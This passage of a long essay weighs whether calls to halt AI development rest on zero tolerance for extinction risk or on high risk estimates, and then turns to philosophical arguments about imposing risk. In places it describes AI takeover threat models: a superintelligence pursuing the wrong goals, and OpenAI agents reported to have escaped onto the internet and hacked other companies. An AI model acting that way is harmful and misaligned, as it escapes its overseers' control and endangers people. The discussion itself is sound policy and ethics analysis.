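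In 2023, Colbourn accepted that people could choose a 1% risk for themselves, but in 2024 he considered the same risk unacceptable from an industry. He may have become stricter in the thirteen months between the two statements, but the simpler explanation is that he cares about who decides as well as how large the risk is. His position is close to the moral principle because it condemns imposing the risk. However, it permits a risk that the principle's strictest supporters would refuse even after a vote, on behalf of the people who voted no.

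In the 2023 post, Colbourn also wrote that protections against superintelligent AI "need to be perfect", which reads like a demand for zero. He gave the practical reason that disaster would come through "the tiniest crack in our defence". He was arguing that a small flaw would create a large risk, not that a small risk is intolerable.

### Speakers whose meaning stays open

Other people have used absolute language and then qualified it. The essay *On extinction risk over time and AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity must refuse to risk extinction from now on, because a society that keeps accepting such risks will eventually die of one. But it allows developers to continue if AI convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction, or if the alternative is a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent worldwide tyranny. Under the first exception, the limit of zero applies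 to increases in total risk, so a dangerous AI system could still be allowed if it reduced other risks by more than it added.

Yoshua Bengio's position is harder to classify. His remark that "the tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe is unacceptable sounds like the moral principle. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable", but he was speaking of the destruction of democracies as well as extinction. It is hard to believe he would forbid everything that has any chance of destroying a democracy.

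Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* suggests a very low limit instead of zero. He wanted society to make sure that the probability of disasters like extinction is "infinitesimal", and to avoid experiments with a "non-trivial" risk of creating uncontrolled AGI. He also wrote that any rational decision has to weigh the pros and cons, which someone who held zero as a moral principle would not do with a risk of extinction. He gave no number, so it is unclear whether one in a million would be small enough.

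Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, first presented the demand as a rule, then softened it under questioning. On Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he defined provably safe AI as AI with a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. The host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, since you can kill someone by hitting them with it. Meindertsma admitted that he didn't know what the standard should be and left it to mathematicians and AI safety experts to set one. He thought development could resume once there was agreement that people could do it "to some degree, safely enough".

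That phrase allows for some risk, but he might have meant the risk of minor harms and still wanted a guarantee against extinction. He also wasn't convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system. If nobody can, his original rule would be a permanent ban, but his final standard might not be.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, wants a pause "until it's safe". In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she praised NASA for working to improve safety even though it still has accidents, so she doesn't seem to expect perfection of other technologies. She also thought a decision never to build AGI should take account of other dangers that AI might reduce, but she considered none of them pressing enough to justify rushing now. She hoped a democratic process would settle differences between people with more and less tolerance for risk.

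Those answers fit the slogan better than the moral principle. But on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Elmore summed up the basic case for a pause as "we don't know what we're doing". That objection concerns ignorance and doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. She told The Inside View that if fifty years of research brought no assurance of safety, humanity might decide not to build the technology at all. She didn't say how strong the assurance would have to be, so it is unclear whether she would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

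Someone can call for a ban on developing more powerful AI and still accept a probability of extinction above zero. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on the grounds that other measures might reduce the risk "but not to an acceptable level". This wording implies that some level would be acceptable to the author. Because the author thinks human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, the author can call for a ban without working out what that level is.

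## Do calls for a halt rest on zero tolerance or on high estimates?

The best-known advocates of a halt to AI development mostly try to raise people's estimates of the extinction risk, rather than lower the risk people will accept. Either change could persuade someone to support a halt, because a person should want development to stop if their estimate exceeds the highest risk they would accept, provided that stopping would reduce the danger.

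### The case made by Yudkowsky and Soares

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's reasoning in *The Problem*. They argue that AI will not stop improving once it matches people. Programs for the board game Go took a year to progress from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. They also argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly. MIRI concludes that if researchers build one with anything like today's understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

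According to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), Soares told The Times that the chance of extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue. He told The Spectator that someone born today is more likely to die because of AI than to graduate from high school. On their book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the book's certain-sounding title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might still save the friend.

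They deny that their case relies on a tiny probability. Another page on the site, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, answers "No". They don't think such a proof is possible, because a proof covers a mathematical model of a machine and the real machine may behave differently. Their example is the "rowhammer" attack, in which a program changes a memory cell without writing to it, by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side. Even if a proof were possible, they doubt that it would be worthwhile, and they "approve of society taking justified risks". They compare AI to a car speeding towards a cliff, and say they wouldn't make such a fuss about a car with faulty seatbelts. They therefore ask for less than PauseAI, which wants superhuman AI to be "provably safe".

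Yudkowsky and Soares propose a drastic policy because their estimate of the risk is so high. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that humanity was not ready and not on track to become much readier, and called on governments to "shut it all down". But he and Soares don't want the halt to last forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. When critics object that sick people whom AI might have cured would die during a delay, the two reply that superintelligence would kill the same people. That reply works if the chance of extinction is 95%, but if it were 0.4%, a sick person might well prefer to take the risk.

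Soares has another argument for people who think 95% is far too high. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he described a plane without landing gear, whose builders think they have an 80% chance of making some during the flight. Nobody would want to board it, and he added that even the optimists building AI see about a 10% chance that it kills everyone. A listener who accepts the optimists' figure should still want a halt if the highest risk they would accept is below 10%.

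### How much risk would Yudkowsky accept?

Yudkowsky has said he would accept a risk far above zero. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recalls him saying that he would take any solution with at most a 50% chance of doom, but couldn't find the source. Longterm Wiki's article *AGI Ruin* summarises the essay as claiming that catastrophe is nearly certain without major breakthroughs in alignment theory, whatever developers intend.

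Yudkowsky was comparing a 50% risk with near-certain death. Someone trapped in a burning building may jump from a window with even odds of surviving, but would not make the same jump for fun. We therefore can't infer from the 50% figure what risk he would accept if governments were able to halt AI.

Yudkowsky's limit for dangers he can avoid seems much lower. In an exchange headed *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, he wrote that he doesn't take on long-term projects with a one-in-2,000 chance of success, but "I sometimes avoid doing things for dangers that small". Pascal's wager is the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief, because the reward would be infinite. Yudkowsky thinks people who worry about extinction shouldn't argue this way, because someone who says any probability is enough, however small, no longer has to care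 about the evidence.

He would also rather people stopped quoting p(doom) and asked each other for the minimum policy that "would prevent extinction". Answering that question still requires a threshold for acceptable risk. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked whether the policy should bring the risk down to 50%, 10%, 1% or 0%, and another suggested a level similar to the risk of nuclear war.

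### Hubinger, Hinton and Christiano

Evan Hubinger, replying to Coxon's resignation, gave an estimate much lower than Soares's but still more than 10% within a decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. In the same post, he said he believes the company is trying its best. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced AI, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

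Gulf Daily News reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about later ones that might improve themselves. His estimate is therefore a reason to stop building more capable systems, but not to withdraw the ones people already use. He could also hold this estimate without supporting a halt, because he could have a high threshold for acceptable risk or think that the danger would be just as great if Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on.

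Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity in the next decade. That phrase would also cover a chance of one in a billion, so it makes Hubinger's warning sound as if it should worry only people with zero tolerance. Most people would find the chance he warned of, more than 10%, intolerable.

Geoffrey Hinton has given at least two estimates of the risk from AI. Bensinger and colleagues quote him saying he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In 2024, he said he put the existential threat above 50%. According to the fuller quotation in ControlAI's collection, he usually doesn't give the higher figure, because other people think the risk is lower. The 10% may therefore reflect his respect for colleagues' judgment as well as his own view. Someone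 who would accept a risk of up to 1% should still want a halt at either estimate.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is the chance that AI could overthrow the government, not that it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* attributes two earlier guesses to him, a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. None of these figures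 is an estimate of extinction risk.

Christiano wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was rapidly improving, and American companies could not then slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Mowshowitz adds that the pause should last until alignment is ready too. Christiano could support resuming work while some risk remained.

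Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, has come closer to arguing from a low threshold. ControlAI quotes him as saying in April 2024 that people shouldn't be inventing the technology until they "can prove unequivocally" that it is safe. Someone who agrees can oppose inventing it without estimating the danger, as long as nobody has produced that proof.

### Crossing estimates with thresholds

The table compares four estimates with four thresholds. The 0.4% is roughly the superforecasters' median, the 5% and 14% come from the survey of AI researchers, and the 95% is Soares's minimum estimate. These figures cover different periods and outcomes, but in the table they all stand for the chance that the same AI project causes extinction. The table is also based on the assumption that a halt would remove the risk.

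| Estimated risk | Threshold of zero | Threshold of one in a million | Threshold of 1% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Halt | Halt: 4,000 times the limit | Continue | Continue |
| 5% | Halt | Halt: 50,000 times the limit | Halt: 5 times the limit | Continue |
| 14% | Halt | Halt: 140,000 times the limit | Halt: 14 times the limit | Halt: 1.4 times the limit |
| 95% | Halt | Halt: 950,000 times the limit | Halt: 95 times the limit | Halt: 9.5 times the limit |

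Thirteen of the sixteen combinations lead to a halt. A person with zero tolerance wants a halt whatever the estimate, and a person who puts the risk at 14% or more wants one at any of these thresholds. The two can therefore campaign together until both are convinced that the risk is low.

The columns for zero and one in a million contain the same answers. A column for Joseph Miller's limit of one in ten thousand would match them, although he set that limit for each new model. Someone who accepts any of these estimates does not need zero tolerance to oppose AI development. Zero tolerance would make a difference only if developers could show that the risk was below one in a million, which is 4,000 times lower than the smallest estimate in the table.

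Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against dangers with a probability of one in a million, which makes a threshold that low less eccentric than it may sound. But taking a precaution is usually a much smaller sacrifice than giving up an activity. Drivers wear seatbelts because of a small risk of a fatal crash, but they still drive. Lewis's observation therefore supports spending money on AI safety more strongly than it supports stopping AI at that level of risk.

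Continuing AI development can include work to reduce its risks. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 0.4% but believes that this justifies major efforts to understand and reduce it.

People rarely give both their estimate of the risk and the highest risk they would accept. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected the two separately. The median estimate of doom was 15%, and the median respondent considered it unacceptable to develop AGI at a risk of 1% or more. However, only twelve people gave an estimate and at most seven gave a threshold, so the poll is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

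The commenters' thresholds varied widely. One person set theirs at 80%, partly because they thought an AI that took control would probably still help people solve problems such as poverty. Another called any answer that amounted to a million expected deaths "monstrous", which rules out a risk of about one in eight thousand at today's population.

### How each argument can fail

An argument for a halt that rests on a high estimate of extinction risk fails if the estimate falls far enough. Suppose MIRI's conclusion depends on four claims: that AI will far surpass people, that it will pursue goals, that the goals will be wrong, and that this will cause human extinction. A reader who is 99% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, arrives at a 96% chance of extinction. At 70% each, the chance is 24%. At 30% each, it is 0.8%, a risk that someone with a 1% threshold would accept.

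The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post about the book, is much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. He suspects that they have overlooked practical obstacles to scenarios such as an AI inventing self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's surface within days. But he thinks readers who agree with only a quarter of the book will still want governments to be more cautious. A quarter of Soares's 95% estimate is about 24%, well above every threshold in the table, though a reader could agree with a quarter of the book without accepting a quarter of its estimate. More caution could also mean much less than a halt.

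A warning can lower the estimate it was based on by prompting people to act. ControlAI quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as saying in 2025 that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", but that he is optimistic because humanity would work together if the danger were high. If he is right, p(doom) falls because people respond to the danger, so the lower estimate would be no reason to call off the response.

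Advocates with high estimates should be able to say what would change their minds. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Such events are a reason to raise estimates, so long periods without them should be a reason to lower them. However, Lawfare observes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable since 2022, although much has changed in AI. A reader may reasonably wonder what evidence would make him less pessimistic.

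Unlike an argument from high estimates, an argument from zero tolerance would still support a halt if developers cut the risk from 10% to one in a billion. But many other activities might carry a risk that small, so its supporters would have to condemn those too or explain why AI is different. A limit of zero also gives developers less reason to make their systems safer, since they would have to stop even after reducing the risk a hundred-million-fold.

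### Can such estimates guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from earlier crashes, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

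A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is accurate, because someone can overestimate rare disasters ten-thousand-fold and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million danger. To be 95% confident of seeing the first score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

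Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. People also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and called this optimistic, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would only call a figure optimistic if it were about a thousand times lower.

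Their conclusion is partly about political legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to leave AI development unrestricted and to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

In a comment on the AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, policies should also work well in case it is high. He added that Narayanan and Kapoor then can't be confident in their own claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique or rare events can still be useful to policymakers.

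Low estimates are no easier to justify than high ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a projection from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology instead of the future systems people fear. Häggström, an advocate with a double-digit estimate, concedes that nobody can calculate the risk exactly, but thinks the situation as a whole points strongly towards extinction if someone builds superintelligence soon. An argument like that can support a halt without a precise figure, because someone whose threshold is 1% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 95%. That person would still need some reason to believe the risk isn't one in a million, which no forecaster's record can provide.

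Zero tolerance seems to escape this problem, because its supporters need to know only that the risk isn't zero. Narayanan and Kapoor say the estimates may be vastly too high, but not that extinction is impossible. Very low thresholds above zero avoid the problem almost as well. If you think there is just a one-in-a-thousand chance that Soares's 95% is right, that alone adds about 0.1 percentage points to your own estimate, roughly a thousand times a limit of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the one in a thousand is itself a guess.

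But their criticism also poses a problem for zero tolerance. They point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, although nobody can show that the chance of one is zero. People who want to ban AI but not to spend fortunes on defence against aliens must explain why AI is different. The natural answer, that AI is far more likely to kill us, depends on an estimate of the risk.

A threshold of zero also makes the objection about legitimacy harder to answer. Reasonable people can reject a claim that the risk is 10%, but they can more easily reject a ban that would stand even if the risk were one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of justification on those who want to restrict AI. A defender of zero tolerance has to place it on the companies, by arguing that they are endangering other people. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also give high estimates of the risk, make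 a similar complaint that nobody has asked the public whether they consent to having their lives "put on the line".

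## Is it wrong to impose any chance of extinction?

Drivers, airlines and factory owners all endanger people who never agreed to it, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop. Anyone who holds that AI companies may not impose even a tiny chance of extinction therefore has to explain why extinction is different. Extinction can't be reversed, and it would end all future lives and projects as well as present lives. The people exposed to the risk haven't consented, and some stand to gain much more than others. Most of these reasons support a very low limit on the risk rather than a limit of zero. The argument from consent leads most directly to zero, but it would also forbid most of modern life.

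### The taxi at the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* by imagining you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released when he wrote.

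Häggström concedes three differences between the cases. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also far greater with AI, both in lives and in benefits. And the driver asks for permission, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people who might die. He thinks all three differences give Altman even more reason than the driver to hold back.

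The difference in stakes doesn't clearly support that conclusion. Jumping the gap is foolish because each passenger would gain so little for a 1% chance of dying. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the jump might be worth it at the same odds. The comparison depends on whether AI's benefit to each person is closer to saving five minutes or to reaching the hospital.

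In the taxi example, Häggström would accept a nonzero risk of extinction. He wouldn't object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of killing everyone, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he won't call such a risk forbidden based on that calculation, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

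Scott Aaronson calls a person's threshold for extinction risk from AI their "Faust parameter", and has put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström says only that his is far above 10^-30 and far below his double-digit estimate of the present risk. He concludes that companies act wrongly by building ever more powerful AI without "meaningful guarantees" that it won't kill everyone. Since he accepts some risk, by "guarantees" he must mean strong evidence that the danger is very small, rather than proof that there is none.

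### Nobody left to recover

Irreversibility alone can't make every chance of a harm unacceptable. Death is irreversible for each person who dies in a plane crash, and people still fly. Extinction differs because nobody could learn from the mistake, compensate the victims or rebuild, whereas after a crash investigators look for the fault and engineers fix it, which makes later passengers safer.

A common justification for taking small risks is that choosing the option with fewer expected deaths saves lives over many cases. This justification is weaker for a choice made only once, as Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Making them compulsory will almost certainly save lives, because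 random variation largely averages out over so many accidents. This averaging doesn't happen in a single, unrepeated choice. Hansson compares a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 50 people with a one-in-ten chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but he sees no compelling reason to prefer it if the choice comes up only once.

Even if people made every decision by counting expected deaths, a catastrophe such as nuclear war wouldn't average out over many decisions. Neither would extinction, so a company can't defend a small chance of it by promising that such risks do more good than harm in the long run. A cautious person may reasonably set a much lower limit on that chance than expected deaths alone would suggest, but this doesn't show that the limit should be zero. Extinction by a pandemic would be just as irreversible, so irreversibility is a reason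 to choose whatever makes the total risk of extinction lowest, with or without AI.

### Future lives and unfinished projects

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The process harms the people who die in it, and many may suffer. It is a separate question whether the absence of people afterwards would also be bad.

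The moral philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% catastrophe. Only the death of everyone would prevent all the good lives that might have followed. Other philosophers add that science, art and the search for a just society would be left unfinished, or that the universe might lose its only beings capable of moral choice. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", although it would kill nobody.

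Counting future lives greatly increases the expected loss from extinction. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If extinction would take that many lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to ten billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if only today's eight billion people count. Someone who would accept a risk of one in ten thousand for the sake of benefits to people alive now should therefore accept a risk 1.25 million times smaller, no more than about one in 12.5 billion, if they start counting future lives and the benefits stay the same.

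That limit is extraordinarily low, but not zero. To reach zero this way, you would have to give humanity's future infinite value, and then judge every decision solely by its effect on the chance of extinction, however slight. Even very large finite values cause trouble. Some of Bostrom's estimates include people living in other galaxies, and on those figures a 10^-30 chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström points out that anyone who took such sums literally could hardly cross a street.

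Torres rejects the idea that the absence of future people is itself a loss, and holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity gradually died out, that would not necessarily be bad. A violent extinction would still be the worst possible catastrophe, because it would kill the most people. Those who saw it coming might also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters don't, because they couldn't take comfort in the thought that life would go on without them.

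But on Torres's view, a catastrophe that kills everyone isn't different in kind from one that kills 99% of people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is roughly as bad as any other risk with 8,000 expected deaths, so someone who holds this view needs another reason to set a special limit on the risk of extinction. A few philosophers think the world would be better without people, but most of them also condemn killing anyone to bring that about.

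Häggström has some sympathy for the argument from future lives but now considers it an impractical detour. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill you and everyone you love by 2030. That may be good advice for persuading the public, but leaving out future lives removes the main reason for setting a far stricter limit for extinction than for a disaster that kills most people.

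### Consent and the problem of the veto

If endangering people without their consent is wrong in itself, the size of the danger shouldn't matter. An absolute right not to be endangered without consent would therefore justify setting the acceptable probability of extinction at zero.

Giving everyone a veto over the risks imposed on them would also stop nearly everything else. Hansson points out that you could forbid strangers to drive in your town, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke affects their health. The result would be "a society of stalemates". A veto wouldn't guarantee a halt to AI either, since someone with a disease that AI might cure could veto the halt.

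Some philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions instead of what they have actually agreed to. Hansson doubts that this gives an answer, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. One person might refuse any chance of extinction while another accepts a small one in return for a longer life, and both could be rational.

Häggström accepts that informed consent, as doctors seek it from patients, can't work for projects that affect everyone. Giving each person a veto would block every such project, but without vetoes some people would face the danger with no chance to opt out. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Like the world vote that Greg Colbourn suggested, such elections would settle who chooses the limit but leave open what it should be.

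Democratic consent is also harder to obtain for a risk of extinction than for a dam or an airport. American voters could give the leading companies permission in an election, but more than nine in ten of the people at risk live in other countries, and children and future generations couldn't vote at all. These are good reasons to want broader agreement and to be more cautious without it. They don't show that the acceptable probability is zero, because governments allow many other dangers on which the same people have no vote.

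### Who gains from the risk?

Extinction would kill everyone, so the possible loss is shared more evenly than the harm from most technologies. But the gains from AI are shared unevenly, since a shareholder in an AI company might become very rich while a farmer with no internet connection gains almost nothing.

Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Its benefits to the country as a whole may exceed the harm to health, but the people next door breathe the fumes and receive only a small share of the money. An analyst who only adds up benefits and harms across the population will miss this unfairness. Hansson therefore presumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what could override that right.

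Hansson concludes that a person's exposure to risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to their advantage. He considers the whole exchange of risks and benefits. You put up with other people's driving and they put up with yours, or you live near a factory that makes something they use while they live near one that makes something you use. Requiring a direct benefit to each person at risk would be too strict, because most drivers do nothing for the pedestrians they endanger. A large enough benefit to someone else isn't sufficient to justify a risk, because people could then sacrifice one another for profit. Hansson also requires the exchange to be fair, because a society could otherwise leave all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

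By this standard, an AI company might wrong the farmer even if the chance of extinction were one in a million. But the company or the government could put this right by giving the farmer a fair share of the benefits, such as cheap medicines, even if the AI became no safer. Hansson's rule therefore requires zero risk only where people get nothing worthwhile in return. It would also forbid risks so large that no fair share could make up for them. That limit would vary from person to person, because a healthy twenty-year-old has more to lose than a dying patient who hopes for a cure.

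Another of Hansson's examples shows why people may refuse to decide by expected deaths alone. Gas is leaking in a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, but the manager might reasonably refuse to put so much of the danger on one person. This concern for fairness gives less support to a special rule for extinction, because the risk of extinction falls on everyone.

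### Absolute bans and the two skiers

None of these arguments leads to a workable limit of zero, so a defender of zero might treat causing extinction as forbidden, whatever good would come of it. Some philosophers hold such views about other acts. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Few people would object to an absolute ban on knowingly causing human extinction. But it is hard to decide what the ban implies for an act that probably won't cause extinction, though it might.

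Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. The first is to forbid any act that has any chance of causing the prohibited outcome, but almost every act has some such chance. If Anscombe's rule worked this way, no court could convict anyone. The second is to forbid an act only when the outcome is certain, but almost nothing is certain, and the ban would allow a 99% chance of extinction. The third is to set a cutoff, such as 1%, below which good enough consequences can justify the risk.

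Any cutoff looks arbitrary, since it is hard to say why the limit should be 1% rather than 0.9%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a deeper problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), using a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers them. Your moral theory tells you to shoot deliberate killers but never to kill someone who is endangering others by accident, and you can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

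Suppose the cutoff is 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either skier, because 8% is below the cutoff. But if you shoot both, the chance that at least one was innocent is 1 − 0.92^2, or about 15%, so the theory permits each shot but forbids the pair. You could avoid this conflict by judging the shots separately, but Jackson and Smith then consider a case where a single bullet would hit both skiers. Firing it would be one act with about a 15% chance of killing an innocent person, so the theory would forbid it. It seems absurd that you could shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

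AI companies could create the same problem. If the cutoff were 1%, two companies might each want to release a system with an independent 0.8% chance of causing extinction. Each release would fall below the cutoff, but together they would carry a risk of about 1.6%. We can't tell from the cutoff alone whether either company should stop, or which one.

### Can a cutoff be rescued?

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) proposes a separate limit on the risk to each potential victim. On this view, you may shoot both skiers because neither faces more than an 8% chance of being wrongfully killed by you. This works only because the possible victims are different people. Two AI systems that might cause extinction would endanger the same people, so each person's risk would still rise to 1.6%.

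Huemer adds that limits on the risk to each person can lead to terrible choices even when the victims differ. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The theory forbids the shot but permits the bombing, because each city has only a 10% chance of destruction.

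In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney defends judging each choice separately. On this view, if you kill both skiers with one bullet, you have made two choices, just as a person who presses one button to do two things has decided to do both. But if you can only shoot both skiers or neither, there is one choice, and its risk is above the cutoff. Whether you may fire the bullet therefore depends on whether you could have shot the skiers separately. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks every way of saving absolutism has a drawback at least as serious.

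Tarsney also answers the charge that cutoffs are arbitrary. Suppose you have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house, and you believe that keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is the better choice by a principle that almost everyone accepts, because it is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some levels. So the 50% cutoff follows from the argument and isn't arbitrary. It would be far too high a limit for extinction, since it would allow a 49% risk. But Tarsney treats it as a minimum standard that other moral principles could tighten, and notes that the cutoff can fall close to zero when people are very unsure how good or bad their options are overall.

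The cutoff could instead apply to the total risk from everyone's actions. Huemer objects that jurors would then need stronger and stronger evidence as other juries used up the permitted risk of convicting an innocent person. This objection is powerful in criminal justice, where each trial endangers a different defendant, but weaker for extinction, because every dangerous AI project threatens the same population. Countries already share limits on pollution for a similar reason. Someone would have to decide how to divide a shared limit on extinction risk between companies, but it wouldn't permit a series of releases whose combined risk was too high.

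An absolutist can also give up the fixed cutoff and weigh the risk of the forbidden harm against the benefits, as long as no benefit can outweigh a harm that is certain to happen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100 points, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. Saving lives then never justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of just under 10% of killing one.

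Applying this to AI would mean deciding how bad extinction is relative to the greatest benefit AI could bring. If extinction is a million times as bad as that benefit is good, a company could never justify causing extinction for certain, but a large enough benefit could justify a risk just below one in a million. The same risk might not be justified for a second system, because the first might already have delivered most of the benefit.

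## Do repeated small extinction risks add up to near certainty?

A hundred AI systems that each have a 0.8% chance of causing extinction carry a combined risk of about 55%, compared with 1.6% for two. Several writers cite this growth to argue that humanity should refuse even a small risk of extinction, because a species that keeps taking small risks will eventually die out. Their mathematics is right if the risks continue and don't shrink. But it supports limiting the total risk, which is not the same as requiring every act to carry zero risk.

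### The formula

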